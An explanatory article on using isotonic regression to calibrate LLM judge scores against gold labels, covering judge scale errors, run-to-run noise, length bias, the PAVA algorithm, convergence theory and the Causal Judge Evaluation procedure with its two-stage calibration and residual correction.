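# Isotonic regression for calibrating LLM judge scores, and which score errors it removes

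## What are judge scores and gold labels, and why calibrate one against the other?

Isotonic regression is a statistical method that fits a curve that never falls. People who evaluate AI systems use it to correct the scores of an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another system's responses, usually against a written rubric. The judge score, written S, is the number the judge gives a response. Judge scores are cheap and widely used. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented deployments.

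The evaluator usually wants to know something else, such as the mark an expert would give or whether a customer was satisfied. The trusted, expensive measurement of this is the gold label, written Y. In Causal Judge Evaluation, a recent evaluation procedure built around isotonic regression, it is called an "oracle label". A gold label need not come from a person or be free of error. In the main test of Causal Judge Evaluation, a stronger model supplied the labels at about 16 times the judge's price. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, agreement among expert raters was only 0.41 in their first round and 0.71 in their second, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025, *Rating Roulette*). Calling a label "gold" means that the evaluator has chosen to treat it as the target, so any error in it carries over into whatever is fitted to it.

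Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 responses from one system, a judge score for each, and money for 50 gold labels. The 50 responses with both a score and a label form the labelled sample, and the aim is to estimate the system's average gold label. Averaging the 50 labels estimates it directly but imprecisely. If labels run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is 0.035. The difference between two systems measured this way has a standard error of 0.05, so a real gap of 0.05 would often go undetected. Averaging 1,000 judge scores with a similar spread brings the standard error below 0.01, but this estimates the average judge score, which may differ from the average gold label. Calibration uses the 50 labelled responses to learn what gold label to expect, on average, at each judge score, then converts all 1,000 scores accordingly. How much precision this gains depends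 on how closely the score tracks the label, since the calibration curve is fitted to only 50 points.

### Three faults of a raw score

A judge can rank every response correctly and still score on the wrong scale. For example, if three responses have gold labels of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, a judge might score them 6, 5 and 4 out of ten. The order is right, but dividing the scores by ten gives an average of 0.5 instead of the true 0.6, and the gap between the best and worst responses is a third of what it should be.

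Real LLM judges can mark far above or below humans. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges mark 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them. On a second corpus, in English, two trained people had marked every essay. Their averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages spread over 15–33% of it. Marks can also shift between versions of the same model. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the ENEM marks by 133 points, enough to make a class whose writing had not changed look much worse.

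Subtracting a constant will not always correct this, because a judge's severity can vary with the quality of the work. On the ENEM essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human mark for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest. Errors in the human marks can produce much of that pattern by themselves, since an essay can land in the bottom fifth partly because its marker was harsh. Sunkavalli therefore repeated the comparison on the English essays, sorting them by one human rater and measuring the judges against the other. The compression of scores towards the middle persisted on two of the four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the last. The correction therefore has to be able to vary with the score, and the evaluator has to estimate it from data on the task at hand.

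Judge scores also vary randomly between runs. A judge that scores the same response three times may return 5, 7 and 6, even though the response has a single gold label of 0.6. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judges three times each with the same prompt and settings. On MT-Bench, a benchmark in which the judge picks the better of two conversations, the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

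How much a judge's scores vary between runs depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of a model's word choices. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports that when 30 responses were each scored five times, the average standard deviation of the repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0 returned identical scores on 94% of items over three runs. A judge this repeatable is not necessarily accurate, because it can still make the same mistakes each time. When Haldar and Hockenmaier used judges to find factual errors in summaries, accuracy was slightly lower with sampling turned off than in a typical sampled run, whereas a majority vote over three sampled runs raised it by 1 to 2.5 percentage points.

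Averages over many responses vary less. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated its judge-based metrics ten times on samples of 200 items per task, and the 95% intervals for the mean scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide. These widths are small compared with the range of scores across all models, but about as large as the gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

Repeated calls to a judge cannot remove all the error in its scores. In Sunkavalli's data, variation between calls accounted for 7.8% of the variance in ENEM scores, and stable disagreement between judges about particular essays accounted for 14.3%. Some of that stable disagreement may follow an identifiable feature, and evaluators worry most about length. For example, if two answers both deserve 0.6 but the second repeats itself for two extra paragraphs, a judge with a length bias might give the first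 a 6 and the second a 7, however many times it is called.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether judges prefer padded answers. On its index, where zero means no preference, three judges favoured the padding, at +0.24, +0.40 and +0.44, while Claude slightly disfavoured it, at −0.12. *AudioJudge* (2025) controlled for quality in a different way, using only pairs of spoken responses that people had rated as ties. Every audio model tested preferred the longer response.

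Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, including the frontier models of April 2026, and found almost no correlation (below 0.011) between the difference in length and the verdict. But they used a single rubric for comparing pairs, and quality varied along with length in those pairs, so the result does not show how those judges treat padding. The direction of the bias also varies between models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which are networks trained to output a score directly, on grade-school maths problems. A DeBERTa model picked the correct answer 83.7% of the time when that answer was the wordy one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. A Llama-based model from AllenAI picked it 56.2% of the time when it was the wordy one and 81.2% when it was the concise one. Length bias seems to depend on both the judge and the rubric, so it needs to be measured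 for each combination.

A judge can be highly repeatable and still have this kind of bias. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself almost perfectly from run to run, yet its choices were 19 percentage points away from an even split between the two positions, even though each pair appeared in both orders. More data does not remove a bias towards a feature when systems differ in that feature. If a judge favours length, a system that writes longer answers than its rivals benefits on every response. The ranking of systems in *AudioJudge* held up well, partly because the length bias did not favour any particular system.

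### What calibration means for a judge score

To calibrate a judge score is to estimate the average gold label among responses that receive that score:

f(s) = E[Y | S = s]

Here E stands for the expected value and the bar for "given". If the responses that scored 8 have an average gold label of 0.62, an 8 is worth 0.62. The function f is the calibration curve, and the calibrated score R = f(S) replaces every 8 with 0.62. For averages, the value of doing this comes from a basic identity of probability:

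E[f(S)] = E[E[Y | S]] = E[Y]

The average of the group averages, weighted by group size, equals the overall average. This identity holds within the population that supplied the group averages. It doesn't establish whether a curve learned on one system's responses also suits another system's, which is hard to determine.

A judge's scores can correlate highly with the labels without being calibrated, because correlation does not change when a constant is added to the scores or they are multiplied by a positive factor. Sunkavalli's 12 judges all had correlations with the human marks between 0.47 and 0.56, even though one scored 30 points too high and another 189 points too low. Calibration does not guarantee a high correlation either. A curve that gave every response the overall mean label would be perfectly calibrated but could not be used to tell which response was better.

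Calibration estimates the expected human label for each judge score, which is different from making the judge's scores look like human scores. Sunkavalli tried several corrections, each learned from 100 human-marked essays, and measured the root-mean-square error on held-out essays. The raw scores had an error of 191 points. Subtracting the average offset reduced it to 160, and a straight-line correction reduced it to 154. Equipercentile mapping, which gives the judge's scores the same distribution as the human marks, did worse, at 178. Sunkavalli attributes this to overfitting, but we would expect about the same result without it. The human marks have a standard deviation of about 180 points, and a typical judge correlates with them at about 0.51. The best straight-line prediction then has an error of 180 × √(1 − 0.51²), or about 155, while scores stretched to the full human spread have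 an error of 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.51)), or about 178. When the correlation is only moderate, the expected labels E[Y | S] are less spread out than the human marks, so good estimates of them must be too.

An error of 154 points per essay makes a judge nearly useless for decisions about single essays. With the severe judge Nova Lite, an offset correction learned from 100 essays still left 26% of essays on the wrong side of a 600-point pass mark. Calibration works much better for group averages. Correcting each version of Claude Sonnet on 100 essays removed the spurious 133-point decline and left an error with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Evaluators who compare systems need the average, so a calibrated judge can be useful to them even if it shouldn't be trusted to grade individual students.

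"Calibration" has an older use in machine learning, where it describes a classifier's confidence. A spam filter is calibrated if 80% of the emails it gives an 80% chance of being spam are spam. When the gold label can only be 0 or 1, E[Y | S] is the probability that the label is 1, and the two meanings coincide. In general, though, a judge score of 8 out of 10 is not a probability or a measure of the judge's confidence in its grade, and the gold label can be any number.

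### Where the method came from

Statisticians developed isotonic regression in the 1950s for problems in which they knew the direction of an effect but not its shape. For instance, a larger dose of a drug should not lower the share of patients who respond, but the exact curve may be unknown. Miriam Ayer and four colleagues published a way to compute such fits in 1955. Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan used the method in 2002 to turn classifiers' raw scores into probabilities. Their reasoning also applies to LLM judges. If the scores put cases in roughly the right order, the curve from score to outcome should rise, and the data can determine its exact shape.

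The practice of substituting a quick measurement for a slow or costly one developed separately, first in medicine and then in economics. In 2019 Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed the surrogate index, which combines several short-term outcomes into a prediction of a long-term one, so that economists can assess a policy years before the long-term outcome is known. They tested it on a job-training programme in California, using employment in the first quarters after the programme to predict employment over nine years. In the evaluation of AI systems, the judge score corresponds to early employment and the gold label to the nine-year record.

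Causal Judge Evaluation combines these two lines of work. Landesberg published it in December 2025, and a version co-authored with Narayan followed in January 2026. The method fits an isotonic curve from judge score to gold label on a labelled sample, adds a procedure for estimating averages and their uncertainty, and uses some fresh gold labels for each new system to check that the curve still applies. The paper calls the calibration step AutoCal-R in early versions and reward calibration in the January 2026 version.

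In its basic form, isotonic regression uses only the judge score as input and assumes that the expected gold label never falls as the score rises. Within that constraint, the labelled sample determines the shape of the curve. Which of a judge's three faults can such a curve correct: the wrong scale, the random variation, or the bias towards features such as length?

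## How does isotonic regression turn labelled scores into a rising curve?

Which of these faults the curve can correct depends on how the labelled sample determines its shape. The evaluator starts with n responses, each with a judge score S_i and a gold label Y_i. Among all functions f that never decrease, isotonic regression finds one with the smallest total squared error on these responses:

minimise Σ (Y_i − f(S_i))², subject to f(s) ≤ f(t) whenever s ≤ t

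Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fit the simplest version of their calibration curve by solving this problem on the labelled sample. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a slope, polynomial degree or smoothing setting. Without the constraint, if no two responses had the same score, f could pass through every label and would copy the noise in each one.

Here are eight labelled responses in order of judge score, with the values that isotonic regression gives them:

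| Judge score S | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label Y | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Fitted value f(S) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The labels mostly rise with the score, but they fall from 0.30 to 0.20 and again from 0.70 to 0.60 to 0.50. The fit removes both falls and leaves the other labels unchanged.

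### Averaging neighbours that are out of order

When two neighbouring labels are out of order, such as 0.30 followed by 0.20, the best curve gives both responses the same value. A curve that gave the first response a lower value than the second could always be improved. If the first value were below 0.30, raising it slightly would reduce the error. If it were 0.30 or more, the second value would be higher still, and lowering the second value slightly towards 0.20 would reduce the error. The single value with the smallest squared error for both labels is their average, 0.25.

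The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, or PAVA, applies this step repeatedly. It goes through the labels in order of score and starts a new block with each one. Whenever the newest block has a lower average than the block before it, the algorithm merges the two and gives the merged block the average of all its labels. It then compares the merged block with the one before it, and keeps merging until the newest block's average is no lower than the previous block's or no earlier block remains.

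In the example, the first two labels, 0.10 and 0.30, are in order. The third, 0.20, is below 0.30, so PAVA merges the two at their average, 0.25, which is still above 0.10. The next two labels, 0.40 and 0.70, are also in order. The sixth, 0.60, is below 0.70, so those two merge at 0.65. The seventh, 0.50, is below 0.65, so it joins them, and the three labels average 0.60. The last label, 0.80, stays on its own. If the fourth label had been 0.65 instead of 0.40, the block at 0.60 would have been below it, and PAVA would have merged all four labels at about 0.61.

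The fitted curve therefore rises in steps between flat blocks, each a run of scores that share one fitted value. The data determine where the blocks begin and end. Each merge removes one block, so n labels allow at most n − 1 merges. After sorting, the time PAVA takes therefore grows only in proportion to n. This makes it practical to refit the curve thousands of times, as Causal Judge Evaluation does when it estimates uncertainty.

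A formula gives the same answer without running the algorithm. Guntuboyina and Sen (2017), in *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression*, a survey of the theory, state it for the fitted value r_j of the j-th response:

r_j = min over v ≥ j of [ max over u ≤ j of the average of Y_u, ..., Y_v ]

Among runs of labels that include the sixth response's label, the highest average is 0.65 for runs ending at the sixth label, 0.60 for runs ending at the seventh, and 0.65 for runs ending at the eighth. The smallest of these is 0.60, which matches the table.

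The same method works when the gold label is either 0 or 1, such as whether a customer was satisfied. The average in each block is then the share of 1s. Yang and Barber (2017) note in *Contraction and uniform convergence of isotonic regression* that the least-squares fit is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of a rising probability in this case.

### Ties and weights

Two responses with the same judge score must receive the same calibrated score, because f takes only the score as its input. The evaluator therefore averages the labels at each distinct score before running PAVA, and weights each average by its number of labels. If two responses both score 0.4 and have labels of 0.20 and 0.60, they enter as one value of 0.40 with a weight of 2. If the label at the next higher score is 0.30, the pooled value is (2 × 0.40 + 0.30) / 3, or 0.37, instead of the unweighted 0.35. scikit-learn's *IsotonicRegression*,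 a widely used Python implementation, handles ties by following a 1977 paper by Jan de Leeuw. Other uses of isotonic regression sometimes let tied items take different fitted values, but here that would give one raw score two calibrated scores.

Weights are also useful when the labelled sample over-represents some scores. Suppose an evaluator labels half of the low-scoring responses and a tenth of the rest. Each label in the first group represents two responses and each label in the second represents ten, so weights of 2 and 10 restore the true proportions. *Isotone Optimization in R* (De Leeuw, Hornik and Mair, 2009) extends PAVA to weights, different rules for ties, and repeated measurements, such as several expert marks for one response.

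### The closest point in a cone

Geometry explains several properties of the fit. The eight labels, in order of judge score, are the coordinates of a point in eight-dimensional space. All lists of eight numbers that never decrease form a region of that space. Isotonic regression projects the labels onto this region, meaning that it finds the point in the region closest to them.

With two responses, the never-decreasing pairs fill the half of the plane where the second coordinate is at least as large as the first. The pair (0.30, 0.20) lies outside this region, and the nearest point in the region is (0.25, 0.25), on the boundary. With n responses, n − 1 such conditions define the region, which is a closed convex cone. It is closed because it includes its boundary, convex because the average of two never-decreasing lists is also never-decreasing, and a cone because multiplying a never-decreasing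 list by a positive number keeps it in order.

A closed convex set has exactly one point closest to any given point. For isotonic regression, Guntuboyina and Sen give the test that identifies it. The list r is the fit if and only if

Σ (Y_i − r_i)(c_i − r_i) ≤ 0 for every never-decreasing list c

Geometrically, the line from the fit to the labels never makes an acute angle with a line from the fit to another point of the cone. If it did, moving the fit slightly toward that point would bring it closer to the labels.

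Two choices of c give a useful identity. The list of all zeros and the list 2r both lie in the cone. Putting each into the test shows that Σ (Y_i − r_i) r_i is at least zero and at most zero, so it equals zero. It follows, as in Pythagoras's theorem, that

Σ Y_i² = Σ r_i² + Σ (Y_i − r_i)²

In the example, the squared labels add up to 2.040 and the squared fitted values to 2.015. The difference, 0.025, is the squared distance between the labels and the fitted values. The second and third responses each contribute 0.05² to it, and the fifth and seventh each contribute 0.10².

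The projection acts on the gold labels, and the judge scores only determine their order. The eight fitted values would be the same whether the judge had scored the responses 1 to 8 or 2, 3, 5, 30, 31, 60, 80 and 99. Describing calibration as "projecting the raw scores" is therefore imprecise. When sorted, the raw scores already rise, so they lie inside the cone and a projection would return them unchanged. The projection removes disorder in the labels, which bears on claims that it filters noise out of the scores.

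### Same average, less spread

On the labelled sample, the fitted values have the same average as the labels. PAVA replaces the labels in each block with their average, which keeps the block's total, and therefore the overall total, unchanged. The projection test gives the same result, since adding or subtracting a constant keeps r in the cone. In the example, both averages are 0.45. The judge scores also happen to average 0.45, but squaring every score would change that average without changing the fit.

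The fitted values can also be found by plotting the running total of the labels: 0, 0.10, 0.40, 0.60, 1.00, 1.70, 2.30, 2.80, 3.60. If a string is pulled tight beneath these points from the first to the last, its slopes are the fitted values. The string touches the points at 0.10, 0.60, 1.00 and 2.80 and passes below the other points between its ends. Because it starts and ends where the running total does, the fitted values add up to 3.60, as the labels do.

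Isotonic regression makes the average calibrated score equal the average label in the data used for fitting, even if the judge is useless. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a jury of three LLMs to mark diagnoses on four criteria, and fitted a separate isotonic curve for each juror and criterion. The labelled data were 300 expert-panel scores of diagnoses by LLMs and 30 of diagnoses from the ward. After calibration, the average gap between jury and experts was zero "by construction", in the paper's words. Calibrating randomly generated marks on the same data would also have produced an average gap of zero. To check whether a curve is accurate on average, an evaluator needs labels that weren't used to fit it.

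The fitted values are also no more spread out than the labels, in the precise sense that the labels majorize them. One list majorizes another with the same total if, for every k, its k largest entries add up to at least as much as the other's k largest. In the example, the two largest labels add up to 1.50 and the two largest fitted values to 1.40. For the three largest, the sums are 2.10 and 2.00, and for the four largest, both are 2.60. Equivalently, Σ φ(r_i) ≤ Σ φ(Y_i) for every convex function φ, which follows from applying Jensen's inequality to each block. With φ(x) = x², this means the variance cannot rise. In the example, it falls by about 6%, from 0.0525 to 0.0494.

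This comparison is between the fitted values and the labels. The calibrated scores can have a wider or narrower spread than the raw scores. For example, an isotonic fit would widen the scores of the judge that gave 6, 5 and 4 out of ten to responses worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. In the hospital study, calibration narrowed the range of scores. The jurors marked more strictly than the experts, so the curves raised their marks, but the high marks had little room to rise because no mark could exceed 5.

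### How errors in labels and in scores affect the fit

Isotonic regression limits how much damage errors in the gold labels can do. Suppose the same responses, in the same order, have two different sets of labels, Y and Y′, with fits r and r′. Both fits lie in the cone, so each can serve as c in the other's projection test. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

Σ (r_i − r′_i)² ≤ Σ (Y_i − Y′_i)(r_i − r′_i)

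The right-hand side is at most the distance between the two sets of labels times the distance between the two fits, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing both sides by the distance between the fits shows that the fits are no further apart than the labels, a property called non-expansiveness. For example, if the seventh label drops from 0.50 to 0.35, the three values in the last flat block fall from 0.60 to 0.55. The labels move by 0.15, and the fit moves by √3 × 0.05, or about 0.09.

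Yang and Barber prove that the same bound holds for other ways of measuring distance, including the largest single change. If no label moves by more than 0.05, no fitted value does either. Their proof uses the fact that replacing two neighbouring entries with their average gives the midpoint between the original list and the list with those two entries swapped. Swapping entries does not change the size of a list under these measures, so averaging cannot increase it. The bound does not guarantee that errors shrink. If the experts mark every response 0.1 too high, the whole fit rises by 0.1.

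No such bound holds for changes in the judge score, because the fitted curve has steps. In the example, raising a new response's judge score from 0.5 to 0.7 leaves its calibrated score at 0.60, but raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the calibrated score from 0.40 to 0.60. If the labelled scores on either side of this step had been 0.449 and 0.451, a change of only 0.002 in the judge score would have produced the same increase of 0.20.

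Errors in the labelled scores can also change the order of the labels when they are sorted by score. Suppose two responses have scores of 0.50 and 0.51 and labels of 0.20 and 0.80. The fit reproduces both labels. If the judge had given the first response 0.52 instead, the labels would be in the order 0.80, 0.20, and the fit would give both responses a calibrated score of 0.50. A change of 0.02 in one score would therefore move both calibrated scores by 0.30.

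To control this kind of error, statisticians also need to assume a limit on how steep the true curve is, known as a Lipschitz constant. *Convergence guarantee for the sparse monotone single index model* (2021) studies isotonic fits in which the variable that orders the data is itself an estimate. Its error bound has one part for noise in the labels, which non-expansiveness helps to limit, and another for error in the ordering variable, which includes the Lipschitz constant. Landesberg and Narayan prove that the projections in their procedure are non-expansive, but this result applies to the values each step projects, which for the calibration curve are the labels, so it doesn't protect against a system that raises its own judge score.

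### Between and beyond the labelled scores

The least-squares problem determines f only at the labelled scores. Any never-decreasing curve through those points has the same error on the labelled sample, so software needs a rule for the scores in between. A step function keeps each fitted value until the next labelled score, while scikit-learn draws straight lines between neighbouring points. In the example, a response that scores 0.45 would receive 0.50 from scikit-learn, halfway between the fitted values 0.40 and 0.60, and a step function would give it either 0.40 or 0.60. The choice makes little difference when many labelled scores lie close together, but with only 50 it can matter in places where the curve rises sharply.

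Outside the labelled range, the constraint gives little guidance. A response that scores 0.95 should have an expected label at least as high as one that scores 0.8, but we can't tell from the data how much higher. The usual solution is clamping, which extends the curve horizontally from each end, so any score above 0.8 receives 0.80 and any score below 0.1 receives 0.10. In H2O, this is the "clip" setting of *out_of_bounds*, which uses the prediction for the smallest or largest score seen in training. By default, both H2O and scikit-learn return a missing value instead, and scikit-learn can also be set to stop with an error. A missing value at least alerts the evaluator, but code that skips missing values when averaging will silently leave out the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

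Clamping also relies on the two least reliable points of the curve. For the lowest-scoring response, every run of labels in the min-max formula starts with that response's own label, so its fitted value is the smallest of the averages over the first label, the first two, the first three and so on. This minimum is never higher than the first label and is sometimes lower, so with noisy labels the fit is too low on average at the bottom of the range. Likewise, it is too high on average at the top. These errors offset each other in the mean of the labelled sample, but not for a target system whose responses mostly score near one end.

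### How accuracy improves with more labels

At any one score, the error of an isotonic fit shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, n, more slowly than the square root for a simple average. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many labels instead of four. Near a given score, the fit averages the labels of m neighbours. If labels scatter around the true curve with standard deviation σ, the noise in that average is σ/√m, which falls as m grows. But the true curve rises across those neighbours, which make up a share m/n of the sample, so a larger m also brings in labels from places where the curve is noticeably lower or higher. The two errors balance when m grows in proportion to n^(2/3), and both then shrink as n^(−1/3).

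Guntuboyina and Sen give the exact limit. For scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the error at an interior score t, multiplied by n^(1/3), approaches

(4σ² f′(t))^(1/3) × C

Here f′(t) is the slope of the true curve at t, and C is a random variable with Chernoff's distribution, which is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of about 0.51. The result assumes that the label errors are independent, with mean zero and finite variance, and that the true curve has a continuous, positive slope around t. Some of the conditions can be relaxed, including the even spacing.

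If the true curve rises by 0.5 from the lowest score to the highest and σ is 0.2, the labels have an overall standard deviation of about 0.25. The formula then gives a typical error at a given score of about 0.06 with 50 labels and 0.03 with 400. These figures are rough because the theory describes large samples. A margin that holds for every score at once must be much wider. Yang and Barber derive one that is valid for any sample size. With 50 labels, σ = 0.2 and averages over 14 neighbours, it is about 0.25 on either side at 95% confidence, or half the curve's total rise.

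Isotonic regression preserves the mean, so the curve's average over the labelled sample equals the average label. The error in this estimate of a system's average still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A curve fitted to 50 labels can therefore give a reasonable average for responses like those in the sample, even if it poorly estimates the expected label at a score of 0.7.

The fit improves faster where the true curve is flat, because wider blocks there don't average away any real differences. *On risk bounds in isotonic and other shape restricted regression problems* (2013) shows that the average squared error ranges from the order of (log n)/n for a constant curve to about n^(−2/3) in the worst case. Its lower bounds suggest that no estimator assuming only that the curve never falls could do much better.

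Isotonic regression fits some rise even when a judge's scores have nothing to do with the labels and the true curve is flat. Guntuboyina and Sen report that the fit to n labels will then have on the order of log n blocks, and that with normally distributed noise its expected total squared error is σ² × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n). For 50 labels with a standard deviation of 0.25, the typical error is 0.075 per response, compared with 0.035 if every response were given the average label. A rising curve is therefore no evidence that the judge is informative, because the method cannot produce a falling one.

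The true curve may also fall in places, for instance if a judge gives its highest scores to padded answers that experts mark down. The fitted curve cannot show this fall, however many labels are added. *Iterative Isotonic Regression* (2013) proves that with more labels, the fit approaches the never-decreasing curve closest to the true curve, which has a flat stretch where the true curve dips. Small dips cause only limited error. If the expected label at a higher score is never more than 0.05 below the expected label at a lower one, then by a lemma of Yang and Barber, the closest never-decreasing curve is within 0.05 of the true curve at every labelled score.

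### A judge that marks from 1 to 5

Many judges give only whole marks from 1 to 5, so many scores tie. Under the tie rule, the evaluator averages the gold labels at each mark. If the five averages rise with the marks, they are the isotonic fit. PAVA changes these averages only when one is lower than the average for the mark below it.

Suppose the 50 labels divide as follows:

| Judge's mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
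|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 10 |
| Average gold label | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Fitted value | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

The responses marked 4 have a slightly lower average label than those marked 3, so PAVA pools the two groups and gives both the average (12 × 0.50 + 16 × 0.48) / 28 = 0.49. If labels at each mark have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference of 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.08, so it could easily be noise. Pooling would be a mistake if the judge really marked those groups in the wrong order.

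For such a judge, the curve has only five values to estimate. Each is an average whose error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels at that mark, so the cube-root rate does not apply. A shortage of labels mainly affects the rare marks. The value for a mark of 1, which has four labels, has a standard error of 0.10, compared with 0.05 for a mark of 4, which has 16. If no labelled response had received a 1, clamping would assign that mark the value for a 2.

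## What does AutoCal-R do beyond fitting the curve?

AutoCal-R, short for "Automatic Calibration for Rewards" in an early guide to Landesberg and Narayan's software, selects the curve's inputs, which may include more than the judge score, and fits the curve. The rest of Causal Judge Evaluation averages the calibrated scores and computes a confidence interval, a range built to contain the true average in 95% of repeated studies.

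### From labels to an average

The January 2026 version of the paper by Landesberg and Narayan sets out the calibration step as an algorithm. Together with the averaging that follows, it runs like this:

1. Split the labelled sample into K folds. A rule based on the prompt's identifier can assign them, so that responses to the same prompt always land in the same fold.
2. Set one fold aside and fit two candidate curves to the rest. The monotone candidate is an isotonic fit on the judge score alone. The two-stage candidate can also use features such as length.
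3. Predict the labels in the fold set aside with both candidates. Repeat this for every fold.
4. Choose the monotone or the two-stage candidate.
5. Refit the chosen type of curve on all the labels.
6. Apply that curve to every response the judge has scored, and average the results.

With 50 labels and five folds, each candidate is fitted to 40 labels at a time and used to predict the other ten. After five rounds, every labelled response has a prediction from a curve fitted without its label. Statisticians call this cross-fitting. The final average uses the refitted curve because it is fitted to all 50 labels, but the held-out predictions are needed later to correct that average.

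To compare systems, the evaluator has each one answer the same prompts, scores all the answers with the same judge, and adjusts the scores with the same curve. Landesberg and Narayan call this the Direct method. They also tried reweighting the base system's old responses to imitate a target system, but this worked badly in their tests, and the current software no longer offers it.

### Two-stage calibration

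The two-stage candidate computes the calibrated score as

R = h(U), where U = rank of g(S, X)

The function g predicts the gold label from the judge score and the extra features, X. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, with a ridge penalty that shrinks its coefficients towards zero to limit how much a few odd labels can change the curve. The output of g, called the index, orders the responses by expected label. The method converts each index value to a rank between 0 and 1, roughly the share of labelled responses with a lower index. An isotonic fit h then maps ranks to labels.

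The isotonic step is useful even though g already predicts labels. A ridge penalty tends to compress predictions towards the middle, and a spline may not match the true shape. The isotonic fit keeps g's order but replaces its predictions with averages of actual labels. It also preserves the average label.

Converting to ranks doesn't change the fitted values of the labelled responses, since isotonic regression uses only their order. It matters for new responses, because ranks don't preserve distance. An index slightly above the highest labelled one and an index far above it both receive the top rank.

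To see how length enters, suppose a judge adds about one point for every 200 words of padding, and experts give no credit for padding. An index that captures this is the judge score minus the word count divided by 200:

| Response | Words | Judge score | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 400 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 600 | 7 | 4 |

A and B have the same index, so they receive the same calibrated score, and B's extra point has no effect. C has a lower index than A, so its calibrated score can't be higher than A's and may be lower, even though the judge scored C higher. The calibrated score can therefore fall as the judge score rises, though it never falls as the index rises.

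The first stage learns from the labels whether longer answers should be rated higher or lower than shorter ones with the same judge score. If experts prefer longer answers, the index will rise with length. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, adding length as an input made the ranking of systems somewhat more accurate.

Two-stage calibration can also give a higher judge score a lower calibrated score when the judge score is its only input. If the gold labels rise up to a judge score of 8 and then fall, the spline can fall with them, and a 10 may get the same calibrated score as a 6. A plain isotonic fit would flatten that fall. Landesberg and Narayan present this flexibility as an advantage, which it is if the fall is real.

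Two-stage mode weakens one of the reasons for using isotonic regression. According to the paper, requiring a rising curve helps prevent "preference inversions", in which the calibrated scores favour the worse response. In two-stage mode, only the relationship between index and calibrated score has to rise, and g can take almost any shape. Any function of score and length is a rising function of itself, so the requirement excludes nothing on its own. The smoothness of the spline and the size of the ridge penalty restrain the fit instead.

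Overfitting is therefore a greater risk. The published algorithm fits g and h to the same training labels. An index that has partly memorised those labels will sort them too well, making the isotonic curve too steep. Landesberg and Narayan note that g could be a random forest or another flexible learner, since the isotonic step preserves the average label regardless. But if a forest sorted its 40 training labels perfectly, the isotonic step would reproduce all of them, including their noise, and the averages would still match, so only labels from the fold set aside can expose the problem.

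### How the default has changed

In an early guide to the library, Landesberg and Narayan listed its calibration methods as "AutoCal-R, isotonic regression, two-stage fallback". The wording suggests that isotonic regression was the default then.

The January 2026 paper recommends two-stage calibration and reserves the monotone fit for cases without extra features. The guide to version 0.2.25 of the library, also by Landesberg and Narayan, gives the same advice. The heading of the paper's algorithm still mentions an "automatic two-stage fallback", but the steps use two-stage calibration by default and fall back to the monotone fit.

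The current Python library, cje-eval, has changed again. Its documentation, *CJE*, covers version 0.11.0 and later. Two-stage calibration is still available, but evaluators have to refit any two-stage curve they saved before version 0.8.0. The documentation reports benchmark results for the default settings separately from results with response length, so the default evidently doesn't include length, and evaluators worried about length bias have to supply it themselves.

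In the paper, AutoCal-R clamps the curve at the lowest and highest labelled scores. The library also attaches a REFUSE-LEVEL warning when a system's judge scores fall outside the labelled range. The warning means that the evaluator should not report the system's average as an absolute figure. The paper suggests triggering it when more than 5% of the system's scores lie outside the range and the curve is flat at its ends. If labels run from 0 to 1, errors on 5% of responses can shift the average by at most 0.05. Neither the paper's algorithm nor the library's overview specifies how the curve runs between labelled scores, so evaluators with few labels should check this in the installed version.

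### Correcting the average

The average of the calibrated scores is only as good as the curve. An evaluator can use the labels a second time to estimate how far the curve is off on average, and then add that amount back. For any fixed function f,

E[Y] = E[f(S)] + E[Y − f(S)]

because f(S) cancels. All n responses have judge scores, so all of them can be used to estimate E[f(S)]. The m labelled responses give an estimate of E[Y − f(S)], the average residual. Adding the two gives the corrected estimate that Landesberg and Narayan recommend:

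estimate = (1/n) Σ f(S_i) + (1/m) Σ (Y_i − f⁻ⁱ(S_i))

The left-hand sum runs over all responses and the right-hand sum over the labelled ones. The curve f⁻ⁱ is fitted without the fold that contains response i. With two-stage calibration, the index replaces S. If the calibrated scores average 0.62 and the held-out residuals average −0.02, the corrected estimate is 0.60.
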